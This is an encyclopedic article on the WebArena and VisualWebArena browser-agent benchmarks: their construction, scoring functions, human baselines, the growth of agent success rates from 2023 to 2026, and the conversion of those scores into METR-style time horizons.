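# WebArena and VisualWebArena as measures of autonomous web-agent capability

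## How WebArena and VisualWebArena were built and first scored, 2023–2024

WebArena and VisualWebArena are benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method, for web agents. A web agent is an AI system that receives a goal in ordinary language and pursues it by clicking, typing and navigating in a browser. It consists of a language model and a harness, the software that shows the model each page, carries out the actions it picks, and may also supply planning, memory or hints. A group at Carnegie Mellon University released WebArena in July 2023, and an overlapping group released VisualWebArena, whose tasks require understanding images, in January 2024. Both benchmarks yield a success rate, which is the share of tasks that the benchmark's scoring program, the evaluator, accepts as completed. The success rate depends on both the model and the harness, and some of the early results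 changed considerably when only the wording of the instructions changed.

Earlier tests of web agents had important limitations. MiniWoB++, a set of small artificial web pages, and WebShop, a simulated shop, let an agent act freely and checked whether it reached the goal, but their sites were much simpler than real ones. Mind2Web used saved pages from real websites, so an agent could visit only the pages that the data collectors had visited. It also scored an agent by comparing its actions with a reference sequence, which is a poor test of success because most tasks on a website have several solutions. An agent that finds a product through the search box loses marks if the reference used the category menu, even though it completed the task. In *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) set out to combine realistic sites, free interaction and varied tasks with a check on the outcome, which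 they call functional correctness.

### Working copies of websites

Zhou and colleagues chose which sites to build by going through about 200 examples from their own browsing histories. Four kinds of site stood out, and they built one of each: a shop, a discussion forum modelled on Reddit, a copy of GitLab (where programmers store code and review each other's changes), and the management system behind an online store, where a shop owner edits products and reads sales reports. They added a map, a calculator, a scratchpad, an offline English Wikipedia and some user manuals. In the benchmark's first preprint, 22.2% of the tasks were on GitLab and 22.4% on the store-management system, a mix that people outside computer science would probably not have produced.

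The sites run on open-source software, and most of their content comes from real websites. The shop lists about 90,000 products, the forum holds 127,390 posts in 95 communities, and the GitLab copy contains 300 code projects, some popular and some obscure. The store-management system uses the official sample data for its software. To save storage, the map covers only the northeastern United States. On each main site, the agent is already logged in as a user with an activity history. For example, the shopper has placed more than 35 orders over two years, and the store owner can change anything in the store.

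Zhou and colleagues give practical reasons for testing agents on copies of websites instead of live ones. Live sites use CAPTCHAs, puzzles that keep automated visitors out. Their content and settings also change without warning, so agents tested in March and June would face different tests. Each copy comes as a Docker image, a self-contained package of software and data, and a researcher can replace a used copy with a fresh one in a few seconds to a minute. The project's instructions, which appear on Ecosyste.ms' *webarena* page, call for this reset after a full run through the tasks, so an order that an agent places in one task may still be in the purchase history during a later one.

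Zhou and colleagues write the environment as E = ⟨S, A, O, T⟩. S is the set of states the websites can be in, A the set of actions, O the set of observations, and T: S × A → S the transition function, which gives the next state for every state and action. T is deterministic, so the same action in the same state always leads to the same result, and differences between two runs from the same starting point should come from the agent. At step t the agent picks an action a_t based on the task sentence, the current observation o_t, and the actions and observations so far. It never sees the whole state, so it may have to navigate through three pages to find the order it needs. A reward function r(a, s) determines from the sequences of actions and states whether the run achieved the goal.

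An observation consists of the page's address, the list of open tabs and the content of the active tab. That content can be raw HTML, a screenshot, or an accessibility tree, which is a compact text description of the page's elements that browsers produce for screen readers and similar software. Zhou and colleagues gave their own agents the tree. Each element in it has a number, so the model can choose where to click from a list, writing "click [1582]", for example, to press the "Add to Cart" button. The other actions are hovering, typing, pressing key combinations, scrolling, opening and switching tabs, going back and forward, and visiting an address. A "stop" action ends the run and includes the answer if the task requires one.

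### The tasks

WebArena has 812 tasks, which its creators wrote from 241 templates. A template is a task sentence with blanks, such as "create a {{site1}} account identical to my {{site2}} one", and each yields 3.3 tasks on average. The writers were told to avoid tasks that one or two clicks could finish and encouraged to add unusual constraints. Tasks from the same template can differ a lot in difficulty. "Fork metaseq" requires making a personal copy of one code project, while "Fork all repos from Facebook" requires finding Facebook's account and copying every project in it.

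The tasks fall into three types. Information-seeking tasks require a text answer, such as the date of the user's last shampoo purchase, and the agent usually has to look through several pages to find it. Site-navigation tasks require the agent to reach the right page, such as the list of code changes waiting for the user's review. Content and configuration tasks require the agent to change the site, for example by writing a post, deleting a scammer's reviews, buying something, or changing a privacy setting.

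About 4% of the tasks are unachievable because the site lacks the necessary information or function, or the user lacks permission, and the correct response is to say so. One task asks for the shop's contact number, which appears nowhere on the site. The correct answer is "N/A", and an agent that makes up a number fails. These few tasks had a surprisingly large effect on the first scores.

### From actions to a verdict

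For information-seeking tasks, the evaluator compares the agent's answer with a reference answer, using one of three functions. The strictest, exact_match, gives a score of 1 only if the two are identical. It suits questions with a single short answer, such as the name of the customer with the most cancellations. The must_include function passes any answer that contains the required text. For example, if the task asks for a customer's name and email address, an answer passes if it includes both "Sean Miller" and "sean@gmail.com".

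Some answers can take too many forms for either method. A walking time of "2h58min" might come back as "2 hour 58 minutes" or "2:58", and in a comparison of walking with driving each time has to go with the right mode of travel. Here fuzzy_match hands the question, the reference and the agent's answer to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, with instructions to grade the answer as a teacher would. Only "correct" earns a point; "partially correct" earns nothing. Zhou and colleagues checked 40 of these judgements by hand and agreed with 39. They also generated 900 dates and 900 durations in assorted formats, and GPT-4 judged every one correctly. That is decent evidence for dates and durations, which make up 49 of the 82 tasks that depend on GPT-4's judgement. For the other 33 tasks the evidence is thinner. (Later audits found faults in all of this machinery.)

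Tasks that change a site or end at a particular page need a different check. Each has its own small program, which contains a locator and a list of required words. The locator fetches the relevant part of the site through a database query, an API call or a line of JavaScript, and the program checks that this part contains the words.

In one task, the agent has to post a question asking "whether I need a car in NYC". It starts logged in to the forum. It could open the form for a new post, pick the New York forum, type a title and the question, submit, and stop. The individual steps earn no credit, and another route to the same post would score the same. After the run, the evaluator finds the address of the latest post, opens that page and extracts its text. It then uses must_include to check that the address contains "/f/nyc" and that the text contains "a car in NYC". If both checks pass,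 the task scores 1. The same post in a forum about cars scores 0. A post in the right forum that asks about owning a vehicle in New York also scores 0, although a human reader would accept it.

In the July 2023 preprint, Zhou and colleagues required the post to contain the whole phrase "whether I need a car in NYC", so an agent that wrote the more natural "Do I need a car in NYC?" would have failed. The later version of the check accepts that wording.

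### Human and GPT-4 scores on WebArena

For a human baseline, Zhou and colleagues drew one task from each of 170 templates and gave them to five computer science graduate students. The students completed 78.24% of the tasks, taking an average of 110 seconds per task. They did worse on information-seeking tasks (74.68%) than on the rest (81.32%). Half of their failures were slips such as misreading the question, giving a name but forgetting the email address, or leaving part of a form blank. In the other half, they did something other than the task. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that other people might score differently, since an average user may not know what a merge request is. The figure is best read as what technically trained people manage on a first careful attempt at a sample of the tasks, rather than as the highest score possible.

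The models scored far below humans. Each agent could take up to 30 actions, and the harness ended a run early if the model repeated an action more than three times on an unchanged page or produced three invalid actions in a row. The prompts varied in whether they had the model reason in writing before each action and whether they included a sentence telling it to answer "N/A" if it believed the task was impossible.

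| Model | Written reasoning | "Impossible" hint | All tasks | Achievable tasks | Unachievable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-bison-001 (Google) | yes | yes | 5.05% | 4.00% | 27.78% |
| GPT-3.5 | no | yes | 6.41% | 4.90% | 38.89% |
| GPT-3.5 | yes | yes | 8.75% | 6.44% | 58.33% |
| GPT-3.5 | no | no | 5.10% | 4.90% | 8.33% |
| GPT-3.5 | yes | no | 6.16% | 6.06% | 8.33% |
| GPT-4 | yes | yes | 11.70% | 8.63% | 77.78% |
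| GPT-4 | yes | no | 14.41% | 13.02% | 44.44% |
| Human | – | yes | 78.24% | 77.30% | 100% |

The hint did GPT-4 a lot of harm. With it in the prompt, GPT-4 declared 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible. On the Facebook task, for instance, it searched for "Facebook", saw no projects of that name, and stopped, when the account it needed was one click away under the "Users" heading. Without the hint its success rate rose from 11.70% to 14.41%. (The 54.9% figure already stood in the July 2023 preprint, as 428 tasks, so it may describe an earlier run than the one behind the 11.70%.)

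The percentages in the table fit a total of 36 unachievable tasks, so they can be converted to task counts. With the hint, GPT-4 completed 95 tasks, 28 of them by correctly saying that the task could not be done. Without it, GPT-4 completed 117, including 16 of the unachievable ones. Deleting the one-sentence hint therefore raised the number of feasible tasks it completed from 67 to 101, a gain of about half. The same deletion lowered GPT-3.5's total, because much of its score had come from "N/A" answers and it did no better on the feasible tasks without the hint. An agent that answered "N/A" to everything would have got those 36 tasks right and scored about 4.4%, not far below text-bison-001.

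GPT-4's best score also rose, from 10.59% in the preprint to 14.41% in the paper that Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024) published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Both versions tested the same model, gpt-4-0613, but the benchmark and the harness had changed. According to the project's notes on Ecosyste.ms, the team re-examined the whole dataset in October 2023, corrected the annotation errors it found, and ran new tests with better prompts. Later comparisons usually start from the 14.41% score.

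GPT-4 was inconsistent even where it succeeded, completing every variant of only four of the 61 templates analyzed for consistency. In one failure described in the preprint, GPT-4 was asked for the best-selling product of 2022 and took its answer from the store's home page, which shows best-sellers from recent purchases, instead of generating the yearly report. In another, it kept typing "DMV area" into a search box that already contained those words until it ran out of steps.

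### VisualWebArena

An agent can do WebArena's tasks from text alone, but much of the web also requires looking at images. A shopper who wants a green polo shirt, for example, may have only the photograph to go by. *VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo and colleagues, 2024) introduced 910 new tasks, written from 314 templates, that all depend on visual information. In 25.2% of them, the request includes one or more pictures, as in "Add something like what the man is wearing to my wish list." The benchmark reuses WebArena's shop and forum and adds a classifieds site with 65,955 listings, collected from Craigslist over three weeks, with names and contact details replaced by invented ones. For the 46 tasks that are unachievable, the agent must explain why instead of just answering "N/A", and fuzzy_match grades the explanation.

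The scoring also needed new functions. The simplest is must_exclude, which fails a result that contains forbidden text. If the task is to reduce the price of a car to $25,000 and update the description, the evaluator checks that the new price is there and that the old one, $30,000, is gone. Two other functions check images. The first, eval_vqa, uses BLIP-2, a small model that answers questions about images. For the wish-list task, BLIP-2 is given the product photo from the wish list and asked whether it shows a polo shirt and whether the shirt is green. The task passes if both answers are yes. This avoids the need to list every green polo shirt in the shop, but it makes the score depend on how accurately a fairly weak model interprets the photo. The second function, eval_fuzzy_image_match, compares two pictures using a standard measure of structural similarity and passes them if they score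 above a set threshold, which suits tasks where the agent has to post a particular image.

Koh and colleagues also tested Set-of-Marks, a new way of showing pages to a model that they adapted from earlier work on image prompting. A script draws a numbered box around every clickable element before taking the screenshot, and the harness supplies a matching list of the numbers with any text the elements contain. The model can then choose an element by its number, for example by writing "click [31]". A model given a screenshot and an accessibility tree instead has to work out which line of the tree belongs to which button in the picture.

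The VisualWebArena paper compared four set-ups built on GPT-4 Turbo and its image-reading version, GPT-4V. The first received only the accessibility tree. The second also received BLIP-2 captions for every image on the page. The other two gave GPT-4V the screenshot and the captions, one with the tree and one with Set-of-Marks.

| Agent | Classifieds | Reddit | Shopping | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
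| GPT-4, text only | 5.56% | 4.76% | 9.23% | 7.25% |
| GPT-4 with captions | 8.55% | 8.57% | 16.74% | 12.75% |
| GPT-4V with screenshot | 8.12% | 12.38% | 19.74% | 15.05% |
| GPT-4V with Set-of-Marks | 9.83% | 17.14% | 19.31% | 16.37% |
| Human | 91.07% | 87.10% | 88.39% | 88.70% |

The largest gain, 5.5 points, came from adding captions, when the model still received no images. But captions lose detail. One task shows a city skyline and requires finding that city's forum. BLIP-2's caption described only a skyline with many tall buildings, while GPT-4V identified the city as Pittsburgh from the company logos on the towers.

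Set-of-Marks added 1.3 points overall. It helped on Reddit (12.38% to 17.14%), helped a little on Classifieds (8.12% to 9.83%), and made no difference on Shopping. These figures follow the paper's results table; its prose swaps Reddit and Classifieds. Koh and colleagues attribute the gains to pages with many small, closely packed pictures, where the tree poorly represents which items are next to each other. That is plausible, but the whole improvement amounts to 12 tasks out of 910, and the model's settings made its choices partly random. Google's Gemini-Pro did slightly worse with the marks (5.71%) than without them (6.04%). Worked examples made a bigger difference for that model, raising its score in the screenshot set-up from 2.86% with none to 6.04% with three.

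Seven college students achieved the human success rate of 88.7% on a sample of 230 tasks. Several had helped write the benchmark, so they may have known the sites better than an ordinary user would, although none attempted tasks they had written themselves. They often failed because they stopped searching too early, giving up on finding a particular image after five or ten minutes or naming the cheapest product without looking through every page of results. Koh and colleagues point out that a strong agent should be good at this kind of search and could outperform people.

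The agents of early 2024 could not do so. GPT-4V with Set-of-Marks succeeded on 30.1% of the tasks that were easy both visually and in the actions they required, and on 8.9% of those that were hard in both respects. Some failures had little to do with vision. In one task, this agent gave up on an order because the "add to cart" button was slightly below the visible part of the page. In another, it put the right item in the cart and began to check out, then stopped because it concluded that the item did not fit the request. The GPT-4V agent without the marks, when correcting a phone number, kept adding the new number after the old one until it ran out of steps. None of the agents managed to add the red product in the second row of a page to the cart.

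In a mid-2024 appendix, Koh and colleagues added results for newer models. GPT-4o, OpenAI's successor to GPT-4V, scored 19.78% with Set-of-Marks. The openly available Llama-3-70B, using captions alone, scored 9.78%, up from 0.66% for its predecessor, Llama-2-70B.

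## How agents' success rates rose, 2023–2026

As the table shows, the best published success rate on WebArena rose from GPT-4's 14.41% to 75.7% in May 2026. The last two rows give the developers' own figures. WebTactix's comes from its project page, and Oyamada, Takeoka and colleagues (2026) reported the result for the Japanese company NEC's browser agent in *cotomi Act*. The figures for the systems from SteP to OpAgent come from Steel.dev's public leaderboard, and a comparison table by Oyamada and colleagues gives the same scores for SteP, Operator, CUGA and OpAgent.

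| Date | System | Model behind it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | WebArena's own baseline | GPT-4 | 14.41% |
| April 2024 | SteP (ASAPP) | GPT-4 Turbo | 33.5% |
| October 2024 | AgentOccam with a judge (Amazon) | GPT-4 Turbo | 45.7% |
| January 2025 | Operator (OpenAI) | GPT-4o, further trained for computer use | 58.1% |
| February 2025 | CUGA (IBM) | undisclosed | 61.7% |
| October 2025 | Claude Code with GBOX | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a model that locates items on screen | 68.0% |
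| December 2025 | ColorBrowserAgent | GPT-5 | 71.2% |
| January 2026 | OpAgent | Gemini 3 Pro and a trained Qwen model | 71.6% |
| February 2026 | WebTactix | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74.3% |
| May 2026 | cotomi Act (NEC) | not stated | 75.7% |

The table leaves out two entries that were records at the time. Steel.dev lists 57.1% for Jace AI in August 2024 and 66.9% for DeepSky in September 2025. Neither company disclosed its models, and DeepSky's figure has no public source beyond a row in a shared tracker. If Jace AI's figure is right, a small company had nearly matched Operator five months before OpenAI released it, and most of the apparent jump in early 2025 had already happened by August 2024.

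Much of the early rise came from the harness. The GPT-4 version that scored 14.41% in WebArena's own harness reached 35.5% in Agent Workflow Memory, a 2024 system that saves routines from tasks it judges successful and reuses them on later ones. Because several tasks share a template, a saved routine may fit a later task almost exactly. Steel.dev also lists four results for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o: 13.05% in the WebArena team's harness, 19.2% with tree search, 23.5% in ServiceNow's BrowserGym and 37.2% in an academic system, WebPilot. Different groups ran these tests, so the comparison isn't controlled, but a 24-point spread for one model is far too large to be chance.

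### What the agent sees and what it can do

An accessibility tree can run to thousands of words, and a simple harness adds a new tree to the prompt after every action. Oyamada and colleagues found that keeping every past page in full pushed the input to about 57,000 tokens (word fragments) by step 20. To shorten the input, AgentOccam filtered out elements and pruned the page before passing it to the model. The version that scored 45.7% also had a judge, a second use of GPT-4 Turbo that helped select each action, so that score does not measure the effect of shorter pages alone.

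An experiment by Oyamada and colleagues provides better evidence. It used 82 tasks from WebArena-Verified, ServiceNow's 2025 release of the benchmark with corrected instructions, answers and evaluators. They ran each task three times with the same model, Google's open-weight Gemma-4-31B-IT, and varied only its input. With the full tree, the model succeeded in 40.6% of runs. When the harness added short descriptions of what had just changed, such as "New element: [42] button 'Submit'", success rose to 53.3%. Marking only the positions of the changes raised success by 7.3 points.

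Cutting material saved money and time but did little for accuracy. Replacing old pages in the history with the same descriptions of changes reduced the input per step from about 23,900 tokens to 6,300, but raised success by only 1.1 points, or about three runs out of 246. Showing only the visible part of a page, with the full tree on request, cut the time per task from 471 to 184 seconds at similar accuracy. For this model, then, the gain in accuracy came from adding new information to the input. The harness also gives the agent larger actions, such as a command that scrolls straight to an element, which could take tens of steps when scrolling by pixels.

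Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *WEB$HELL*, compared whole interfaces. They gave one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, up to 50 turns per task on WebArena-Verified and changed how it reached the web:

| Interface | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Fetch-then-Explore: cleaned page text in files | 26.4% |
| CLI-Anything Browser: shell commands over the accessibility tree | 57.5% |
| Hybrid of search, browser and files | 57.8% |
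| WEB$HELL | 67.9% |

The lowest score comes from using cleaned text, which is good for reading but loses the buttons and input fields an agent needs to operate a page. WEB$HELL uses fixed rules to turn each page into objects, each with a value, an address and links to its context. A drop-down menu becomes an action with its list of options and its label, such as "clothing size". After each action the interface reports what changed, much as cotomi Act's descriptions do. Fetch-then-Explore was built for search, so the fairer range is 57.5% to 67.9%. The top score belongs to the paper's own system, but a ten-point difference is still large when the model is unchanged.

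### Trying several actions before choosing

An agent without search commits to one action at a time, so an early mistake can make the whole task fail. *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (2024), from members of the VisualWebArena team, lets the agent look ahead. The model proposes several actions, the harness tries them, and the model rates the resulting pages. The search continues from the most promising page and returns to an earlier one if a branch goes badly. With GPT-4o, this method scored 19.2% on WebArena, according to the comparison in *Branch-and-Browse* (2025). SteP had already scored much higher without tree search.

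Search also takes a lot of computation. *WebOperator* (2025) uses three actions per page and a depth of five. A complete tree would have 243 end points, so WebOperator stops after 20 steps per task. Steel.dev lists its success rate as 54.6%, also with GPT-4o, though possibly a different version. The search method evidently matters more than the use of search itself.

WebTactix has the most elaborate search of the systems in the table. According to its project page, one agent first turns the request into explicit constraints, such as a price range or a number of items. The system then tries several actions in parallel browser tabs. For each resulting page, a planning agent summarizes the facts there and proposes next steps. A decision agent compares the summaries and picks a branch. If the branch goes badly, the decision agent can plan again from the same page or return to a branch it passed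 over earlier. The system's success rates were uneven, at 86.4% on the forum, 68.6% on GitLab and 54.2% on tasks that span several sites.

When an agent explores in parallel tabs, the tabs share one account, so an order placed in one tab still stands after the agent abandons that tab. Researchers can reset their copy of a shop afterwards, which customers can't do on a real site.

Cotomi Act avoids this problem with a method that needs less computation. At each step it samples several candidate actions, usually no more than five, and carries out the most common one. Together with splitting some tasks among parallel sub-agents, this raised its score from 74.4% to 75.7% on all tasks, and from 76.5% to 80.4% on the 179 tasks that Oyamada and colleagues used for comparison with people. The overall gain amounts to 11 tasks, of which 7 were in the smaller set and only 4 were among the other 633.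 The 3.9-point gain on the smaller set therefore probably overstates what the method adds.

### Dividing the work between models

A model that plans well may be poor at finding the right spot on a screen. OpAgent splits these jobs. According to Steel.dev, Gemini 3 Pro plans, reviews progress and summarizes, while a separately trained 72-billion-parameter Qwen model identifies the element to act on. This combination scored 71.6%. *OpAgent* (2026) reports that a single model the same team trained for the whole job scored 38.1%, even though that figure counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. The combined system does not use this single model, so the gap does not isolate the effect of dividing the work. Much of it may come from the strength of Gemini 3 Pro. CUGA's 61.7% is also hard to interpret because IBM published the code that coordinates its parts but not the model behind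 the score.

Others divide the work by difficulty to save money. In *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, Wei, Ni and colleagues (2026) let a small model act by default. One monitor detects loops and stalled progress, and another picks milestones at which a stronger model checks whether the agent is still pursuing the user's goal. The large model takes over if the first monitor or a milestone check finds a problem. Across WebArena and OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, they report cutting costs by up to 74.6% with success comparable to using the large model throughout.

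### Training models to use computers

OpenAI took a different approach with Operator, combining GPT-4o's ability to read images with reasoning trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. This training is difficult because a pass or fail after 30 actions does not show which actions caused the result. *OpAgent* describes one solution. The model first learned from examples of planning, acting and locating page elements, then practised on websites with two kinds of reward. A judge model assessed the final outcome without needing a reference answer, and a set of rules gave credit for progress along the way.

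Training has since made much smaller models useful. In April 2026, a nine-billion-parameter open-weight model, A3-Qwen3.5-9B, scored 42.1%, about three times GPT-4's original result. Steel.dev also lists Kimi K2.5, a large open-weight model from China's Moonshot AI, at 58.9% without external tools, about what Operator scored a year earlier. Developers now train models to make choices that early agents never had. For example, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) describes teaching the model to write a script when that is faster and to click when that is simpler.

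If models keep absorbing these skills, elaborate harnesses should matter less. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) argues that additions that improved results with weak models may give little or no gain with strong ones. That seems right for memory and planning aids, but the ten-point differences that Kim and colleagues found with a mid-2026 model suggest that the basic interface still matters.

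### The newest models

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reported WebArena-Verified scores of 67.3% for GPT-5.4 and 65.4% for GPT-5.2, using both page code and screenshots. The difference is about 15 tasks, too few to establish that the newer model is better on this benchmark. GPT-5.4's score also doesn't show that it is worse than cotomi Act, which scored 75.7% on a version of the benchmark with different instructions and evaluators.

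The current flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google appear to have no published score on either version. Their newest models on Steel.dev's list are GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. WebTactix reached 74.3% with an open-weight model. The record of 75.7% is therefore the best published result and does not establish the limit of what AI can do.

The nearest evidence on newer models comes from a benchmark with different tasks. *WebArena-Pro* (2026) reports a success rate of 62.3% for both GPT 6.1 Sol in OpenAI's Codex and Claude Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, with 50 steps per task. The older Claude Opus 4.7, in a different harness, scored 25.3%. The difference in harness explains some of that gap, but the gap still gives reason to expect that current models would also beat the older records on WebArena.

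### VisualWebArena

In 2024, GPT-4V scored 16.37% on VisualWebArena and GPT-4o scored 19.78%. By June 2026, WebChallenger, a harness that splits reading the page and choosing an action into small separate prompts, had reached 48.7% with small open-weight models and no extra training. That is 40 points below the human score of 88.7%, but because WebChallenger used small models, its result is little guide to what the strongest ones could do. Steel.dev lists the same system at 56.3% on WebArena.

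### Why the rows are hard to compare

Oyamada and colleagues mark SteP, Operator, CUGA and OpAgent as using site-specific prompts, which describe a site's interface or how to navigate it. Cotomi Act received only clarifications of the answer format. These are a smaller advantage, but they still help when an evaluator can reject a correct answer for its form. A score obtained with site-specific prompts is weaker evidence of how an agent would perform on sites it wasn't prepared for.

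Step limits vary just as widely. Zhou and colleagues allowed 30 actions. *Branch-and-Browse* searches within 10 steps and *WebOperator* within 20, while NVIDIA gave its Nemotron 3.5 Bolt models 100. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* gives a limit of 150 tool calls for WebArena-Verified. A step in a search can also involve several calls to the model, so agents with the same step limit may make different numbers of calls.

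Some rows cover different tasks or sites. WebTactix completed 594 tasks, failed 205 and had no valid outcome on 13. Its 74.34% score excludes those 13. Across all 812 tasks, the score would be 73.2% if the 13 counted as failures and 74.8% if they had all succeeded. *CI4A* (2026) rebuilt WebArena's sites with a different library of page components, which deepened the accessibility tree from an average of 12.1 levels to 16.2, and its agent's scores are for that version.

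Scores also vary between repeated runs, because a timeout or a page that fails to load can make an agent fail a task it was handling well. NVIDIA's full-precision Nemotron model scored 50.25%, and a heavily compressed version scored 50.86%. This five-task difference is most likely noise, since compression is unlikely to have made the model better at using websites.

### Is 75.7% different from the human score?

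If WebArena's tasks are a random sample of the tasks its creators could have written, a success rate p measured on n tasks has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n) and a 95% margin of error 1.96 times as large. For cotomi Act's 75.7% on 812 tasks, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points and the margin is ±3.0 points. For the human rate of 78.24% on 170 tasks, the standard error is 3.2 points and the margin is ±6.2 points.

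The humans' score is 2.5 points higher than the agent's, with a margin of error of √(3.0² + 6.2²), or about 6.9 points. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a 4-point lead for the agent to a 9-point lead for the humans. This calculation treats the two samples as independent, which is only roughly true because the humans' tasks came from the same 812 tasks.

The agent's margin is also too small, because tasks from the same template resemble each other. If an agent always passed or failed all of a template's tasks together, the 812 tasks would provide only as much information as the 241 templates, and the margin would grow to ±5.4 points. GPT-4's results within templates were far from that uniform, so a realistic margin is somewhere between ±3 and ±5.4 points. This doesn't affect the human sample, which had one task per template.

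Every system for which Oyamada and colleagues give both figures did better on the human comparison set than on the whole benchmark: SteP by 7.3 points, CUGA by 2.6, OpAgent by 3.3 and cotomi Act by 4.7. The humans apparently had somewhat easier tasks, so their 78.24% is better compared with cotomi Act's 80.4% on the same set than with its lower score on the whole benchmark.

That comparison does not settle the matter either, because the agent leads by only about four tasks out of 179. (Oyamada and colleagues give the human set as 179 tasks, but the human score of 78.24% matches 133 successes out of the original 170, and no whole number of successes out of 179 gives that figure.) Three annotators also checked every automatic verdict on the agent's runs and corrected the evaluator's mistakes, so the two scores may not have been judged by the same standard. At most, the evidence supports the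 conclusion that cotomi Act performs about as well on these tasks as five computer science students did on a first attempt.

The order of the leading systems is similarly uncertain. Cotomi Act completed 21 more tasks than WebTactix, but this lead could easily be due to chance if there were more than about 115 tasks on which one system succeeded and the other failed. The rise from SteP's 33.5% to the mid-70s is many times larger than any of these margins.

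## Using WebArena scores to measure the trend in agent capability

The rise in WebArena's best score from 14.41% to 75.7% does not translate directly into a rate of progress, because the share of failures that each percentage point removes depends on the starting score. Improving from 50% to 60% removes a fifth of an agent's failures, while improving from 90% to 99% removes nine-tenths of them with a slightly smaller gain in points. Points on WebArena also cannot be compared with points on a mathematics test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tries to address both problems by converting success rates into lengths of time.

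### From a success rate to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed the 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically take to complete tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the system works. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would.

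METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure for software tasks. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It runs each agent six times per task, checks the runs for cheating, and fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

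Here p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t, h is the horizon, and β is how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance is 50%. Each doubling of t lowers the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), by β. To get a trend, METR plots each model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date. A straight line means a constant doubling time, which for software tasks has been six to seven months over the long run.

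METR's July 2025 study of other domains applied the time-horizon method to other groups' benchmarks, many of which have little published data beyond an overall score. The method can still be used if there is an estimate of how long the tasks take people. For any given horizon and slope, the curve predicts a success rate at each task length, and the average of those predictions is the predicted overall score. The estimated horizon is the one whose predicted score matches the published score. A single score cannot determine both the horizon and the slope, so the slope has to be set separately.

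### Two-minute horizons

The study found that horizons on WebArena and the general computer-use benchmark OSWorld were about two minutes in March 2025, roughly 50 times shorter than in the other domains. The median doubling time across nine benchmarks was about four months, and computer use was improving at a similar pace. In a later note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) put the gap at 40 to 100 times.

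A simplified calculation shows where a figure like two minutes comes from, though it uses assumed inputs and is not METR's estimate. Suppose every WebArena task takes a person 110 seconds, the average for the students who set the human baseline, and β is 1. The horizon is then h = 110 × 2^L seconds, where L is the log-odds of the success rate.

| Success rate | Implied horizon |
|---|---|
| 14.41% (GPT-4, WebArena's own baseline) | 32 seconds |
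| 50% | 110 seconds |
| 58.1% (Operator, January 2025) | 138 seconds |
| 75% | 236 seconds |
| 78.24% (computer science students) | 267 seconds |
| 98% | 27 minutes |
| 99% | 44 minutes |
| 99.4% | about 1 hour |
| 99.97% | about 8 hours |

Operator's score implies a time horizon of a little over two minutes, close to METR's figure. OSWorld gives a similar result. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports a median human time of about 112 seconds on OSWorld tasks and a score of a little over 40% for the best systems at the time, which implies a horizon of about a minute and a half.

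The bottom of the table shows that performance on short tasks says little about performance on long ones. An agent with a one-hour horizon would fail about five of WebArena's 812 tasks, and an agent with an eight-hour horizon would most likely fail none. A difference of five tasks is well within the normal variation between repeated runs, so WebArena scores could not distinguish the two agents, even though one can do far more work than the other.

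The students' row is odder. They can plainly work for hours, but their horizon is under five minutes because they failed about a fifth of the tasks. Half of those failures were slips, which have little to do with a task's length. The formula has no separate term for slips, ambiguous instructions or a faulty evaluator, so every failure lowers the horizon as if the task had been too long.

Near the top of the scale, scoring errors dominate the horizon estimate. Going from 98% to 99%, a difference of eight tasks, adds 17 minutes to the horizon, whereas going from 50% to 51% adds 3 seconds. If evaluators wrongly rejected 5% of tasks whatever the agent did, a flawless agent would score 95% and get a horizon of 14 minutes. METR describes the same problem in its own measurements, explaining that if 2% of a benchmark's tasks are broken, the estimated horizon at 99% reliability is zero for every model.

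### How fast is the WebArena horizon growing?

The growth rate does not depend on the assumed task length, because the number of doublings between two scores is the difference in their log-odds divided by β. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 14.41%, and cotomi Act scored 75.7% in May 2026, a rise of 2.9 in log-odds. If β is 1, that is 2.9 doublings in 35 months, or about one a year.

That is much slower than METR's median of four months, but the slope was an assumption. If β were one-third, the same two scores would imply that horizons doubled every four months, from about 3 seconds to about 20 minutes. Two overall scores are not enough to determine the slope. Researchers could estimate it from success rates on WebArena tasks of different lengths if they also had human completion times for each task.

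Task length may also be the wrong thing to look at. METR notes that on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, though price should be a decent proxy for hours of work. Even on METR's own suite, length leaves much of the difference between success and failure unexplained. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The length of some WebArena tasks is also hard to define. In an unachievable task, for example, a person may need a few seconds or several minutes to conclude that the shop lists no phone number.

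### Why computer use lagged

In 2025, METR suggested that agents had poor tools for clicking. In its January 2026 note, it instead gave poor perception as an example of a cause. Either could hold back an agent that works from screenshots, as Operator did. They explain less about agents that read WebArena's accessibility tree, because those agents do not have to see a button or aim at it. GPT-4 read the accessibility tree and still failed more than 85% of the tasks.

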